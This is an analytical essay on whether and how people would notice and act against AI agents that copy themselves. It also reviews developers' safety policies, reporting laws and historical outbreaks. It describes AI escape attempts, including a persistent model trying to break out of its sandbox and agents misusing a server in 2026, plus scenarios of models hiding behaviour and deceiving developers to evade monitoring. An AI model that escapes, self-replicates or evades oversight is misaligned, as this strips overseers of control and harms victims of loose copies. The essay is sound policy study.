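The earlier people notice the copies, the less harm the copies will have done, and the weaker the case for drastic action. In the earlier example of daily doubling, investigators have 8.3 days before the copies outrun them. If each copy stole $100 a day, together they would have stolen about $43,000 by then. Police forces regularly deal with larger frauds, and no government would disconnect a data centre over this one. Even if the copies filled all 10,000 machines available to them, they would need almost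 three years to steal $1 billion.

An event that does little damage can still persuade people if they understand what it implies. The other conditions then matter more, because people will act on an implied danger only if they trust the evidence for it. The table applies the conditions to four cases.

| Case | Visible | Attributable | Hard to explain away | Harmful enough | Early enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
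| A copy made in a laboratory test | If published | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| A loose but harmless copy | Perhaps not | With effort | Fairly | No | Perhaps |
| A useful copy that people want to keep | Yes | Yes | No | No | Perhaps |
| A criminal's copying agent | Once it does damage | To the criminal first | No | Yes | Doubtful |

People can dismiss the existing laboratory cases of AI replication because researchers told the agents to replicate and made it easy. A more realistic test would answer that objection, but the most realistic test would let an agent replicate across other people's defended networks, which is what researchers want to prevent.

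An escaped copy that has done no harm would be the most valuable warning, since people might still be able to remove every copy. The person who finds it will probably be an engineer looking into an unpaid bill or an unexpectedly busy chip, who may switch the machine off and move on. A trigger would help most here because it would work even if nobody was alarmed. For example, a rule that cloud companies must report any unexplained set of model weights would apply whether or not the copy had hurt anyone.

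A useful copy might have paying customers, and its makers would present it as a success. Anyone who wanted to remove it would have to take it away from people who like it, and justify doing so by arguing about what later copies might do.

The criminal's agent would do enough damage to get attention, but the public would see the damage as a crime committed by a person. Once police arrested that person, many people would consider the matter closed, even though copies of the agent were still running without their owner. People who doubt that AI systems escape by themselves would also be right to say that this agent had not escaped by itself.

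### The smoke-filled room

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill out a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time. When a student sat with two actors who pretended not to care, the figure fell to 10%. Of eight groups of three real participants, five neither reacted nor reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. If each member had decided independently and been as likely to act as a student alone, at least one person would have acted in 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³).

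In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky explains the result as a shared mistake. Nobody wants to look panicky, so each person tries to appear calm while glancing at the others. He argues that a fire alarm helps mainly because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else hears it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving, even though the alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door.

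Yudkowsky claims that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of thinking, will arrive without anything like a fire alarm. "The smoke under the door is always going to be arguable", he writes. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people could conclude that chess was easier than they had thought, and they can say the same about any later achievement. Experts are not much better at judging how close a breakthrough is. Enrico Fermi said in 1939 that he was 90% sure uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. At a conference where well-known researchers agreed that AGI was far off, Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers.

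Replication seems better suited to an alarm than AGI is, because it is easier to settle whether a copy is running on a stranger's computer than whether a system is generally intelligent. People could still disagree about how much the copy matters. An explainer, *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?*, draws a similar distinction between warning shots and fire alarms. It gives an AI trying to break out of a laboratory as a typical warning shot. Its example of a fire alarm is a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, provided people widely agreed that general reasoning would soon follow. AI models reached gold-medal scores in July 2025, but no such agreement came about.

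Grace (2021), whose group AI Impacts studies the future of AI, replies that fire alarms don't have the effect Yudkowsky claims. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, an alarm also rang, but people who sat with actors still stayed in their seats. She also cites a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store that killed ten people, all in the restaurant, where some diners had reportedly been unwilling to leave their meals. She is unsure how good the evidence for that explanation is.

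She thinks people usually escape dangers more slowly, as evidence builds up, discussion spreads, and a few people risk embarrassment early, which makes it easier for others to follow. She accepts that being watched makes people less cautious, though a summary posted under her article, *Beyond fire alarms*, says she suspects a broader cause than the fear of looking scared. She also admits that this gradual process is not obviously enough to handle AI.

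*Pulling the Fire Alarm* (2026), a forum post, fits her account quite well. Its author sounded a personal alarm in the summer of 2026, more than three years after first considering it. The author cited, among other signs, a software job in which AI now wrote all the code, a model partly withheld from release as too dangerous, and the July attack on Hugging Face. No single sign was decisive, and the alarm committed only the author.

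The process Grace describes takes years. It could produce laws and rules before a copy escapes, but it could not play out within the eight days of the example above. So she may be right about how concern grows even if Yudkowsky is right that nothing will force people to agree at the critical moment. Setting triggers in advance is a way to use those years to prepare for an escape that unfolds in days.

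Grace suggests that a fire alarm may help because it doesn't depend on anyone's personal judgement, so a cautious person can defend leaving. Staff at OpenAI who saw agents misusing a package server in June 2026 had to judge for themselves whether that justified stopping a test, and they let it run. A rule to stop any test whose agents reach unexpected parts of the network would have spared them that judgement and the awkwardness of defending it. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay added that people leave buildings when an alarm sounds because teachers have drilled them since childhood. On that view, even an arbitrary sign could work if the people responsible had practised responding to it.

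### What sceptics and worried experts said would move them

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports on a project in April and May 2023 that asked people who disagreed about AI to name the evidence that would change their minds. The participants were 11 sceptics, nine of them "superforecasters" with excellent records at predicting events, and 11 people who were worried about AI. They spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%.

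Participants then looked for questions that could be answered by 2030 and would shift these numbers. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could replicate autonomously and avoid shutdown. Sceptics gave little weight to long theoretical arguments but said they would respond to a real demonstration. Years of progress without such a finding would reassure the worried group. The median worried participant gave the finding a 25% chance, and the median sceptic gave it 1%.

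The Forecasting Research Institute expected the answer to one of the top questions to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups. That figure is an average over both possible answers, weighted by how likely people thought each was, so it can be small even if one answer would change people's minds a lot. Someone who gives catastrophe a 0.12% chance and the finding a 1% chance could, without contradiction, raise their estimate of catastrophe to as much as 12% if the finding occurred (0.0012 ÷ 0.01). Sceptics expected to change their minds very little mostly because they did not expect the finding.

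The wording could make the question hard to settle. One criterion required systems to resist deactivation "in the wild". An agent might meet it by starting a new copy with another cloud company whenever one disappeared, or it might have to do something much harder, such as break into secured computing clusters and hold out there. Nobody tried to remove the copies that Air and colleagues produced, so a sceptic could fairly say in November 2026 that the finding had not yet been made.

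Two AI-caused events with large and rising numbers of deaths would have moved sceptics further, but the median sceptic gave this a 0.2% chance of happening by 2030. It would also be useless as a trigger for action against replicating agents, because copies able to cause such events would probably have spread widely before the second one.

Both groups also said it would be very informative to learn whether their peers had changed their minds. This is sensible, since respected colleagues may know something they don't. But the students in the smoke experiment also took cues from each other, and if every expert waits for the others to act, the group may react less than any member would alone.

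### Catching a model in the act

A developer that catches its own model trying to escape has the transcripts and can repeat the test. But Buck Shlegeris, chief executive of Redwood Research, argued in 2024 that the developer might keep using the model anyway.

Shlegeris imagined a company whose AI systems already do much of its research, and which catches one of them trying to break out. Some staff take this as proof that the model has been working against them. Others reply that AI models often do strange things, and that this one may have been acting out a story from its training data. Withdrawing the model would be very expensive and would give the lead to a competitor that might be less careful. The company can train the model not to repeat the behaviour, and nobody sees it again. Training might have removed the problem, or the model might have learned to hide it. Shlegeris concluded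 that safety researchers should prepare for companies that keep using models they have caught trying to escape, and develop ways to get useful work from those models safely.

One transcript of an escape attempt may be only weak evidence that a model is hostile, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose staff think there is a 10% chance that a model is secretly working against them. Within a year, a hostile model would have a 50% chance of attempting to escape, and a harmless but glitchy model would have a 20% chance. After one attempt, the chance that the model is hostile rises only to about 22%. If staff could show that a harmless model would do this just 1% of the time, the same attempt would raise the chance to about 85%. A company could therefore make its warnings far more persuasive by studying the innocent explanations in advance.

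An event at OpenAI in 2026 partly matched Shlegeris's scenario. The company had trained a model to work alone for very long periods without giving up. *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, quotes the company's account from July. During limited internal use, staff saw unwanted behaviour that their tests had missed. They paused access, wrote new tests based on it, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and restored access under monitoring. Mowshowitz explains that when the model ran into the limits of its sandbox, its persistence led it to try to get out.

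The evidence led OpenAI to stop using the model for a while. A pause followed by repairs may have been the right response, because the model seems to have been pursuing its assigned tasks and nobody reported that it tried to copy itself. But this account mentions no advance decision about how long the pause should last or what result would keep the model switched off for good, and the people deciding whether the model was safe were also the ones who most wanted it to work.

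Shlegeris's argument is weaker once a copy has escaped. A developer that catches an attempt still controls the model and can carry on without immediate consequences. Once the weights are running elsewhere, the company faces victims, lawsuits and perhaps the police, and it can no longer retrain the copy. An escape would probably bring a stronger reaction than an attempt, but the attempt is unfortunately the better time to act.

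### Replication in the developers' own rules

Anthropic and OpenAI have both set triggers for their own action. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that grow stricter as models become more capable. Early signs that a model could replicate autonomously were among the triggers for ASL-3, which required tighter security for the model's weights and more protection against misuse.

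Anthropic used an easier test as an early warning that a model was nearing that threshold. According to the definition quoted in a comment under *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a model triggered the warning if it passed at least half of five tasks, each of which would take a human expert two to eight hours. It passed a task by succeeding once in ten attempts. The commenter found it hard to tell how this test related to the threshold in the policy, and concluded that Anthropic had not clearly changed its policy but might have chosen a poor test.

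Anthropic rewrote the policy in October 2024 and made replication part of a "checkpoint", which it described as the ability to do a wide range of two- to eight-hour software engineering tasks without help. It regarded this ability as a step towards automated AI research and other abilities that might need similar attention, such as autonomous replication. The company aimed to meet the ASL-3 security standard, or be close to it, by the time a model reached the checkpoint.

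An aim is weaker than the rule for real thresholds. Under that version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy or even store a model that had crossed a threshold only with the ASL-3 safeguards in place and after a further assessment. A reader commenting on *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* complained that replication had gone from a threshold to a point where Anthropic promised a closer look without committing to any particular action, and that the company had not explained why. The policy gives part of a reason, which is that one test of general software skill can give early warning of several dangers. That justifies the choice of test but doesn't explain why passing it should trigger a weaker commitment.

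The post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* also points out that the old policy referred to containment, while the new one referred only to security. Containment covers a model copying out its own weights as well as a thief taking them. In practice containment and security overlap, because a limit on outgoing traffic slows both the model and the thief. But a thief starts outside the company, while a model may already have legitimate access to the systems that hold its weights.

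Version 3.0 followed on 24 February 2026, and Air and colleagues report that it dropped replication from the ASL-3 thresholds. Anthropic (2026) gave general reasons for the new version, saying that more than two years of experience had shown the policy's benefits and shortcomings and that it wanted to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Version 3.1, in April, did not restore the threshold. Anthropic described the two changes in this version as minor clarifications, one of which made clearer how much AI would have to speed up AI research to cross the threshold for that ability.

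Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological or chemical weapons. After that, a replication threshold would have added little to the protection of its leading models. But these changes removed the company's promise to respond to replication itself. If a future model copied itself well but raised no new concern about weapons or research, the ASL-3 thresholds would no longer require any response.

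OpenAI took a similar course. Its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked "model autonomy" and put the ability to survive and replicate outside a laboratory at the most dangerous level. The second version, from April 2025, moved replication to a research category, so the ability to replicate no longer holds up a model's release, as Air and colleagues note. OpenAI's stated reason was that it would track only dangers that were plausible, measurable, severe and new, and whose harm would be sudden or impossible to undo. The research categories were for abilities that might cause severe harm but did not yet meet all of these criteria.

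Replication arguably met at least two of these criteria. Researchers had published ways to measure it, and people worry about it mainly because it could cause harm that can't be undone. OpenAI could reply that replication alone isn't severe, since an agent would also need skill at hacking or research to do great damage, and the framework tracked those skills separately. This resembles Richard Ngo's view that replication was useful as a measurement but overrated as a danger. It is a good reason not to stop a release every time a model passes an easy replication test, but a poor reason to have no agreed response, because the framework's other thresholds concern what a model could do, with little about how anyone would regain control of it.

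Both histories also show that voluntary triggers do little to constrain the companies that set them. Each company wrote its own threshold, judged its own models against it and later changed it without needing outside consent. The companies may have had good reasons for the changes, since anyone writing rules for a new technology will get some wrong. But a company can revise a threshold most easily when a model is about to cross it, which is when the threshold would matter.

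### Red lines

Scientists have also proposed limits for all AI developers. In March 2024 a group that included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao met in Beijing and signed a statement on red lines for AI. One red line was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. This covered both exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability.

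The line is strict because it concerns what a system is able to do, so a system can cross it before anything escapes. On a literal reading, systems did so within nine months. Researchers at Fudan University gave human approval by telling their agents to replicate, but the agents then did it without assistance. The researchers made the connection themselves by putting "red line" in their paper's title. No regulator had to respond, because no government had made the line into law or said what would happen if a system crossed it.

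A larger campaign, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, tried to fill that gap in September 2025. More than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, asked governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, with strong enforcement. Segerie's centre in Paris helped organise the campaign. The call let governments choose the red lines, and the organisers gave a ban on unauthorised self-replication as one example.

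Leaving the details open made the call easier to sign, but whether a line can serve as a trigger depends on those details. If governments ban models that are able to replicate, the ban will cover many already in use, including open-weight ones that nobody can recall. If they ban only the act of replicating, they can't act until a model has copied itself. A workable rule might fall between the two, such as a ban on releasing any model that can replicate against active defences in an agreed test. Governments would then need somebody to run the test and the power to stop a release.

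### Duties to report

Existing laws mostly require developers to report certain events to the authorities. The European Union's AI Act requires this for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Amendments brought New York's RAISE Act close to California's law, and it takes effect in January 2027.

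| Rules | Deadline for a first report | Would they cover a loose copy that has hurt nobody? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | "Without undue delay" in the act; 5 days in the code if a model copies out its own weights | Yes, for developers that signed the code |
| California | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Usually not |
| New York | 72 hours | Probably as in California |

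The European code of practice is the only one of these that explicitly mentions the event, listing the exfiltration of weights, including by the model itself, among serious cybersecurity breaches. But the code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it. Companies that did not sign still have to report serious incidents under the act, but the act defines them by harm such as a death, serious damage to property or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure.

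California requires a report on stolen or exfiltrated weights, or on loss of control of a model, only if somebody dies or is injured. A copy that hurt nobody would have to be reported only on other grounds, for instance if the model had deceived its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have covered any escape of weights that gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had yet been hurt.

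Small models could fall outside all three. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token of training text. If Alibaba trained Qwen3.6-27B on 36 trillion tokens, the amount it gave for the earlier Qwen3, the total would be about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below both thresholds. Yet in Air and colleagues' experiment, this model copied itself across servers in four countries. The duties fall on developers, so a cloud company that finds an unexplained copy of an open-weight model need not report it under any of these rules, and the model's developer may never hear of it.

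Every deadline starts when the developer learns of the event, so these laws can shorten the response lag but not, directly, the detection lag. If copies doubled daily, a report filed in California on day 15 would come almost a week after investigators could no longer remove them all. New York's 72-hour deadline would leave about five days to act if the developer noticed the first copy immediately, and none if noticing it took a week. The authorities would still have to choose a response, because none of the three laws specifies what anyone must do about a replicating agent after it is reported.

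## What slow responses to earlier dangers show

Nobody has confirmed a case of an AI system replicating and sustaining itself outside a test, so no reporting law or voluntary trigger has yet applied to one. Evidence on how quickly institutions act has to come from other dangers. The table compares six of them. Two have two rows each because results differed greatly between two coasts with the same seaweed, and between two related viruses 17 years apart. "First effective action" means the first step that could plausibly have brought the danger under control. Some dates are a matter of judgement.

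| Danger | First sign | First effective action | Delay | What prompted action | Could people still undo the damage? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm | 2 November 1988, 9 pm | 3 November 1988, 9 pm | 1 day | Computers slowing to a halt | Yes, within days |
| Conficker worm | 21 November 2008 | 12 February 2009 | 12 weeks | A second version that spread in more ways | Partly; millions of computers stayed infected |
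| Caulerpa in the Mediterranean | 1984 | None for the whole region | No end date | Nothing sufficient | No, though the seaweed later declined |
| Caulerpa in California | 12 June 2000 | 29 June 2000 | 17 days | The Mediterranean's experience | Yes, within about six years |
| SARS | 16 November 2002 | 12 March 2003 | 4 months | Illness among hospital staff | They ended the outbreak, after 774 deaths |
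| COVID-19 | December 2019 | 23 January 2020 in Wuhan; March in much of Europe | 6 weeks; 3 months | Proof of spread between people; later, full hospitals | No |
| Challenger's booster seals | November 1981 | 28 January 1986 | 4 years | Seven deaths | They fixed the design, after the deaths |
| Ozone-destroying chemicals | June 1974 | September 1987 | 13 years | The ozone hole and the prospect of substitutes | Yes, over about 80 years |

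Whether people stopped a danger depended less on how quickly they responded than on how much time they had. SARS spread for almost four months before the world raised the alarm, and people still got rid of it. Chinese authorities locked down Wuhan only about six weeks after the first known cases of COVID-19, but the disease became permanent.

### Two worms

A worm is a program that runs by itself and copies itself to other machines. At about 5 pm on 2 November 1988, somebody released one on the internet, which at the time linked some 60,000 computers. *Computer Security* (1989), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, puts the number infected within hours at up to 6,000.

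Eugene Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University, helped fight the worm and later reconstructed the night almost hour by hour. According to *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991), each copy was supposed to check whether another was already running on the same machine, but one in seven never did. Copies piled up until computers slowed down or crashed, which made the worm easy to notice. Staff at Berkeley found it soon after 10 pm because one machine was unusually busy.

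The overload also delayed the response. At 3:34 am an acquaintance of the worm's author anonymously posted three ways to stop it, but the busy network took well over 24 hours to deliver the message. Spafford found Purdue's machines so slow at 7:30 am that he couldn't read his mail, which included a warning about the worm. He assumed an old hardware fault had returned and asked for a restart. Some sites had disconnected themselves for safety, so the repairs reached them late.

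Berkeley sent out a first repair before 6 am, but it closed only one of the worm's routes. People at Berkeley and MIT already knew of another and had not publicised it. Purdue found out at 2:50 pm, when repaired machines became infected again. By 9:20 pm staff there had confirmed a remedy that took seconds, which was to create a folder with the name the worm would give one of its own files. University experts removed the worm from most sites within two days.

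People were able to beat one of the fastest-growing threats in the table without a plan or anyone in charge largely because the worm was easy to remove. It ran in the computer's memory and deleted its files from the disk, so a restart cleared it and a repaired machine stayed clean. It destroyed nothing, but GAO warned that a few changes to the program could have caused widespread damage. GAO's *November 1988 Internet Computer Virus and the Vulnerability of National Telecommunications Networks* (1989) listed the lack of a central point for security among the weaknesses that had helped the worm spread. By then the Pentagon's research agency had set up an emergency response centre at Carnegie Mellon University.

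Twenty years later, Conficker faced a much larger and more professional group of defenders. On 23 October 2008, four weeks before the worm appeared, Microsoft released a fix for the flaw it used, but one security firm estimated that 30% of Windows computers still lacked the fix in January 2009. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study funded by the Department of Homeland Security, reports that one research institute's sensors were recording about 3,000 attempted infections an hour at 6 pm on 20 November and 115,000 an hour by 9 am the next morning. The rate was doubling about every three hours.

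Every day, each infected computer generated a new list of 250 web addresses, the same on every machine, and tried them all for instructions. The worm's author needed to register only one of them to send orders. Researchers worked out how the list was made and could register the addresses first. For weeks a few of them did this by hand and at their own expense. Full coordination began in early February 2009, at an internet security conference that happened to be taking place. When the group announced itself on 12 February, it had registered every address for the next ten days.

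Four days later a new version appeared that could receive updates without those addresses. Another followed within weeks and generated 50,000 addresses a day across more than 100 national and other registries. The group had less than three weeks to persuade organisations in over 100 countries to cooperate, and some of those organisations wanted court orders. It mostly succeeded, and China, which members had worried about, agreed quickly. But the latest version also let infected machines pass updates directly to each other, so blocking every address would no longer have cut them off. Nearly a million computers received this version, some of them because the group had missed two addresses in March.

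The group contained Conficker in the sense that mattered most to its members. The worm's author never seems to have used the network for anything worse than selling fake antivirus software. But the group didn't eradicate the worm. A year after the outbreak, between five and thirteen million computers still carried the early versions. Many of them ran pirated copies of Windows that their owners rarely updated. Senki's *Conficker Working Group*, an archive of the group's papers, reports that monitoring continues and treats any infection found today as a sign that very old machines are still in use.

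The Rendon Group interviewed 15 of the defenders, who had reason to think well of their own work. It also acknowledged in its report that the worm's author does not seem to have tried very hard. A more determined author might have got past the same defence, since a single unblocked address would have been enough.

### One seaweed on two coasts

*Caulerpa taxifolia* is a tropical seaweed that people keep in aquariums. In 1984 a patch about a metre square, which divers could have pulled up by hand, was growing in the sea below the Oceanographic Museum of Monaco. Sugden (2000), in *Doughnuts with the Prince*, reports that it covered a hectare five years later. That is 10,000 times the area, or a doubling about every four and a half months.

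Few people knew about the seaweed until 1989, according to Verlaque and Fritayre (1994). It might also have seemed harmless, because tropical species often die in cold water. Meinesz and Hesse (1991), in *Introduction et invasion de l'algue tropicale Caulerpa taxifolia en Méditerranée nord-occidentale*, found that it survived winter temperatures of 11 to 13 degrees, but by then it had spread east and west of Monaco.

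Scientists then asked officials to act. According to Times Higher Education's *Green menance in a sea of red tape*, the authorities appointed four committees, which met regularly, but nobody removed any seaweed. People in Monaco gave reassurances, for instance that the seaweed had arrived naturally from the Red Sea or grew only in polluted water. One senior scientist there accused Alexandre Meinesz, who was publicising the seaweed's spread, of stirring up trouble to get money for his laboratory.

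In late 1991 the seaweed patches covered nearly 75 acres, about 30 hectares. The Los Angeles Times article *Fast-Growing Seaweed Moves In on the French Riviera* quoted one professor who thought the Mediterranean was on the brink of an ecological disaster, but added that tourism had not suffered so far. In 1994 volunteers began removing the seaweed each year from one national park, but nobody attempted this along the whole coast. By the time the American television series NOVA covered the subject, the seaweed had spread over more than 30,000 acres and pulling it up by hand was hopeless.

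In California, divers surveying native seagrass for a power plant found the same strain on 12 June 2000 in a lagoon north of San Diego. Their leader saw that the seaweed didn't belong there. *California's reaction to Caulerpa taxifolia* (Anderson, 2005) reports that specialists had samples within three days, agencies met within a week of the identification, and divers began treatment on the 17th day, covering the seaweed with plastic sheets and pumping chlorine underneath. If it grew as fast as it had at Monaco, it had completed about an eighth of one doubling before treatment began.

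The response was fast partly by luck, because trained divers were already working in the lagoon. The failure in the Mediterranean also helped, because the US government had put the seaweed on its list of noxious weeds the year before and nobody had to prove that it was dangerous. No fund existed for invasive seaweeds, but an official at the regional water board thought of treating the invasion as an oil spill, which released $100,000 almost at once and sped up the permits. Woodfield reports in *Noxious Seaweed Found in Southern California Coastal Waters* that press coverage led to the discovery of a second infestation about 75 miles away.

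The Californians heard many of the same objections as the French. Some scientists wanted to study how the plant would grow there before anyone destroyed it, and others doubted that anyone could eradicate it, because nobody in the United States had ever eradicated a marine seaweed. A business that rented out jet skis stood to lose customers, and it wasn't clear who owned the lagoon. Unlike the French, the California team began treatment while it was still negotiating over the use of boats. Slides from the California Water Boards, the state's water regulators, record no seaweed at the second site after November 2002, and officials declared both sites clear in 2006. The work cost about $1.2 million a year.

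Anderson, who helped lead the project, presents it as a model, but he also describes how California's wildlife agency poisoned a lake in 1997 to kill northern pike, an invasive fish, without first winning public support. Residents sued, settlements cost more than $9 million, and the pike were still there when he wrote.

The Mediterranean case is an imperfect warning. The seaweed reached its greatest extent on the French coast in 2007 and then declined, for reasons that remain unclear, according to NEMESIS's *Species Regional Summary*, a database of marine invasions. Later research found that it mostly invaded seagrass meadows that were already in poor condition. Those who predicted disaster were right that people would lose the chance to remove it, but they seem to have overestimated the damage.

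### Why people stopped SARS but not COVID-19

The first known patient with SARS fell ill in southern China on 16 November 2002. Officials there kept the outbreak quiet for months. On 21 February 2003 an infected doctor stayed at a hotel in Hong Kong, and other guests carried the virus to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada. The World Health Organization (WHO) issued a global alert on 12 March, after hospital staff in Hanoi and Hong Kong fell ill. Hospitals then isolated patients, and health workers traced and quarantined their contacts. On 5 July WHO announced that the last known chain of infection had been broken. About 8,100 people had caught the disease.

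COVID-19 moved faster, and at first the authorities did too. Wuhan reported a cluster of unexplained pneumonia on 31 December 2019, scientists published the virus's genetic sequence within two weeks, and the city locked down on 23 January. When WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January, it knew of 98 cases and no deaths outside China. Many governments did little for the next month, which an independent panel later called a lost month. Much of Europe locked down only in March, when hospitals in northern Italy were already full.

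When patients became infectious mattered more than these dates. People with SARS rarely infected others before they felt ill. Christophe Fraser and colleagues argued in 2004 that the share of infections passed on before symptoms largely determines whether isolation can stop an epidemic, and put it at about a tenth at most for SARS. If each patient would otherwise infect three people, isolating everyone at the first symptom leaves 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 new infections per patient, and the outbreak dies out. For COVID-19, one early estimate put the share at 44%. The same perfect isolation then leaves 3 × 0.44 ≈ 1.3 new infections per patient, and the epidemic keeps growing. Isolating people once they had symptoms, which worked very well against SARS in 2003, therefore could not have been enough against COVID-19 in 2020.

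Speed still made a large difference to the number of people infected. In *Nature* in 2020, Shengjie Lai and colleagues estimated that China would have had 66% fewer cases if it had taken the same measures one week earlier, and 95% fewer if it had taken them three weeks earlier. Taiwan had set up an epidemic command centre after SARS, and it began checking passengers from Wuhan on the day of the first report of the outbreak. It recorded seven deaths from COVID-19 in 2020. Taiwan couldn't eradicate a virus that was circulating elsewhere, and it had large outbreaks later, but by then most of its people had access to vaccines.

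SARS was not completely eradicated, because laboratories kept samples. Within a year of the July 2003 announcement that the outbreak had been contained, researchers in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing caught the virus. In Beijing it spread to people outside the laboratory before health workers stopped it. Stored copies of an AI's weights pose the same problem, and far more people can keep a copy of a file than a live virus.

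### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

Some institutions see a warning sign for years and come to regard it as normal. The space shuttle's two booster rockets were built in sections, and a pair of rubber rings sealed each joint against hot gas. The gas was never supposed to reach the rings, but after the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, engineers found that it had eroded one.

The engineers studied the damage, calculated that the ring could lose much more material and still seal, and noted that a second ring sat behind it. They recommended that flights continue. When erosion appeared again, it fell within what they had already accepted. In January 1985, after the coldest launch so far, they found soot behind a first ring, which meant gas had got past it. Later that year they found that the second ring in one joint had eroded too. In July NASA formally barred further launches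 until the problem was resolved, but a manager waived the bar before each flight.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process "the normalisation of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). In her account, people mostly followed the rules, contrary to the popular explanation that managers had knowingly risked lives to keep to a schedule. At each review, people compared the latest damage with the damage they had already accepted and found it only slightly worse. Nobody at these reviews asked whether the joint's designers would have accepted the whole increase at once.

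On 27 January 1986, with freezing weather forecast, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching below 12°C, the temperature of that earlier cold flight. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's own managers overruled them. The rings failed the next morning, and all seven astronauts died.

The engineers had better evidence than they presented. They had concentrated on flights with damaged rings, and the damage seemed to occur in both warm and cold weather. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster added the undamaged flights. Rings were damaged on all four flights at 17°C or below, but on only 3 of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven damaged ones would be about one in 300 (35 ÷ 10,626).

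People had also taken more reassurance from past success than they should have. If every flight had carried a 4% risk of disaster, the chance of completing the first 24 safely would still have been 38% (0.96²⁴). A company whose agents keep overstepping their limits without hurting anyone is in a similar position. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff let a test continue after seeing agents misuse a server. This partly resembles Vaughan's account, but it unfolded over weeks, and OpenAI's report does not describe a series of formal reviews that accepted each new breach.

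NASA grounded the shuttles for 32 months and redesigned the joint. Seventeen years later it lost another shuttle, Columbia, to foam that broke off the fuel tank and hit the wing. Foam had come off on many earlier flights, and managers had grown used to treating it as a maintenance problem.

### Thirteen years to protect the ozone layer

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone there. Ozone blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Nobody had yet measured any loss, and the industry argued that governments should wait for proof.

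The United States acted early by banning most CFC spray cans in 1978, and a few other countries did the same. The switch was fairly cheap because other propellants existed. World CFC production dipped, then rose again as other uses grew.

In May 1985 three British scientists reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. An American satellite had recorded the loss too, but its software had marked the low readings as possible errors, and NASA's scientists were still checking them. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol 28 months later, while the cause was still in some doubt because the main field results tying the hole to CFCs had not yet come out. By then DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had come to support international limits and expected to sell the substitutes.

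The Montreal Protocol at first required countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs, which would not have been enough. But it also required regular reviews of the science, and governments used these to agree on a full phase-out within a few years. United Nations scientists expect the ozone above Antarctica to return to its 1980 level around 2066.

The world could recover from this delay because CFCs don't reproduce. Thirteen more years of emissions added roughly thirteen years' worth of gas, and once factories stopped making it, the amount in the air began to fall by itself. If each molecule had made more molecules, the same treaty would have come far too late.

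### What separated success from failure

Growth makes delay more harmful, but the Morris worm grew much faster than the seaweed and was easier to remove. The outcome depended on whether people could remove copies faster than new ones appeared. A restart and a simple repair dealt with the worm. Divers took a long time to clear each square metre of seaweed, so success depended on how much area it covered. A late response to replicating agents might still succeed if they resemble the worm. If investigators must trace each copy and argue with its host, removal will be slow, as it was for the divers, and the result will depend on how many copies there are.

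Plans helped less than one might expect. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States and Britain as the two countries best prepared for an epidemic, and both handled Covid-19 badly a few months later. Britain had planned mainly for influenza. NASA also fell short, despite having one of the most thorough review systems in engineering. The people who beat the Morris worm and the Californian seaweed largely improvised. Anderson compares most American plans for invasive species to a design for a fire department with no station, firefighters or authority to fight fires.

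The places that responded quickly had people who recognised the danger and could start work without waiting for everyone's permission. California had a federal weed list and an official who could release money. Taiwan had a command centre staffed by people who remembered SARS. Both places had learned from an earlier failure, either elsewhere or at home. That is discouraging for a danger that has not yet occurred anywhere, unless people can learn from tests and near misses instead.

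Who bears the burden of acting early also explains much of the pattern. In late 2008 the security company FireEye blocked another network of hijacked computers, called Srizbi, in the way defenders later blocked Conficker. FireEye stopped after about two weeks because it couldn't afford to continue, and the criminals regained control. For Conficker, ICANN, the body that coordinates internet addresses, waived its registration fees, and most registries charged nothing. Volunteers still did much of the work on nights and weekends. In Monaco, by contrast, admitting the problem would have embarrassed a famous museum, while the harm from doing nothing fell on the whole coast.

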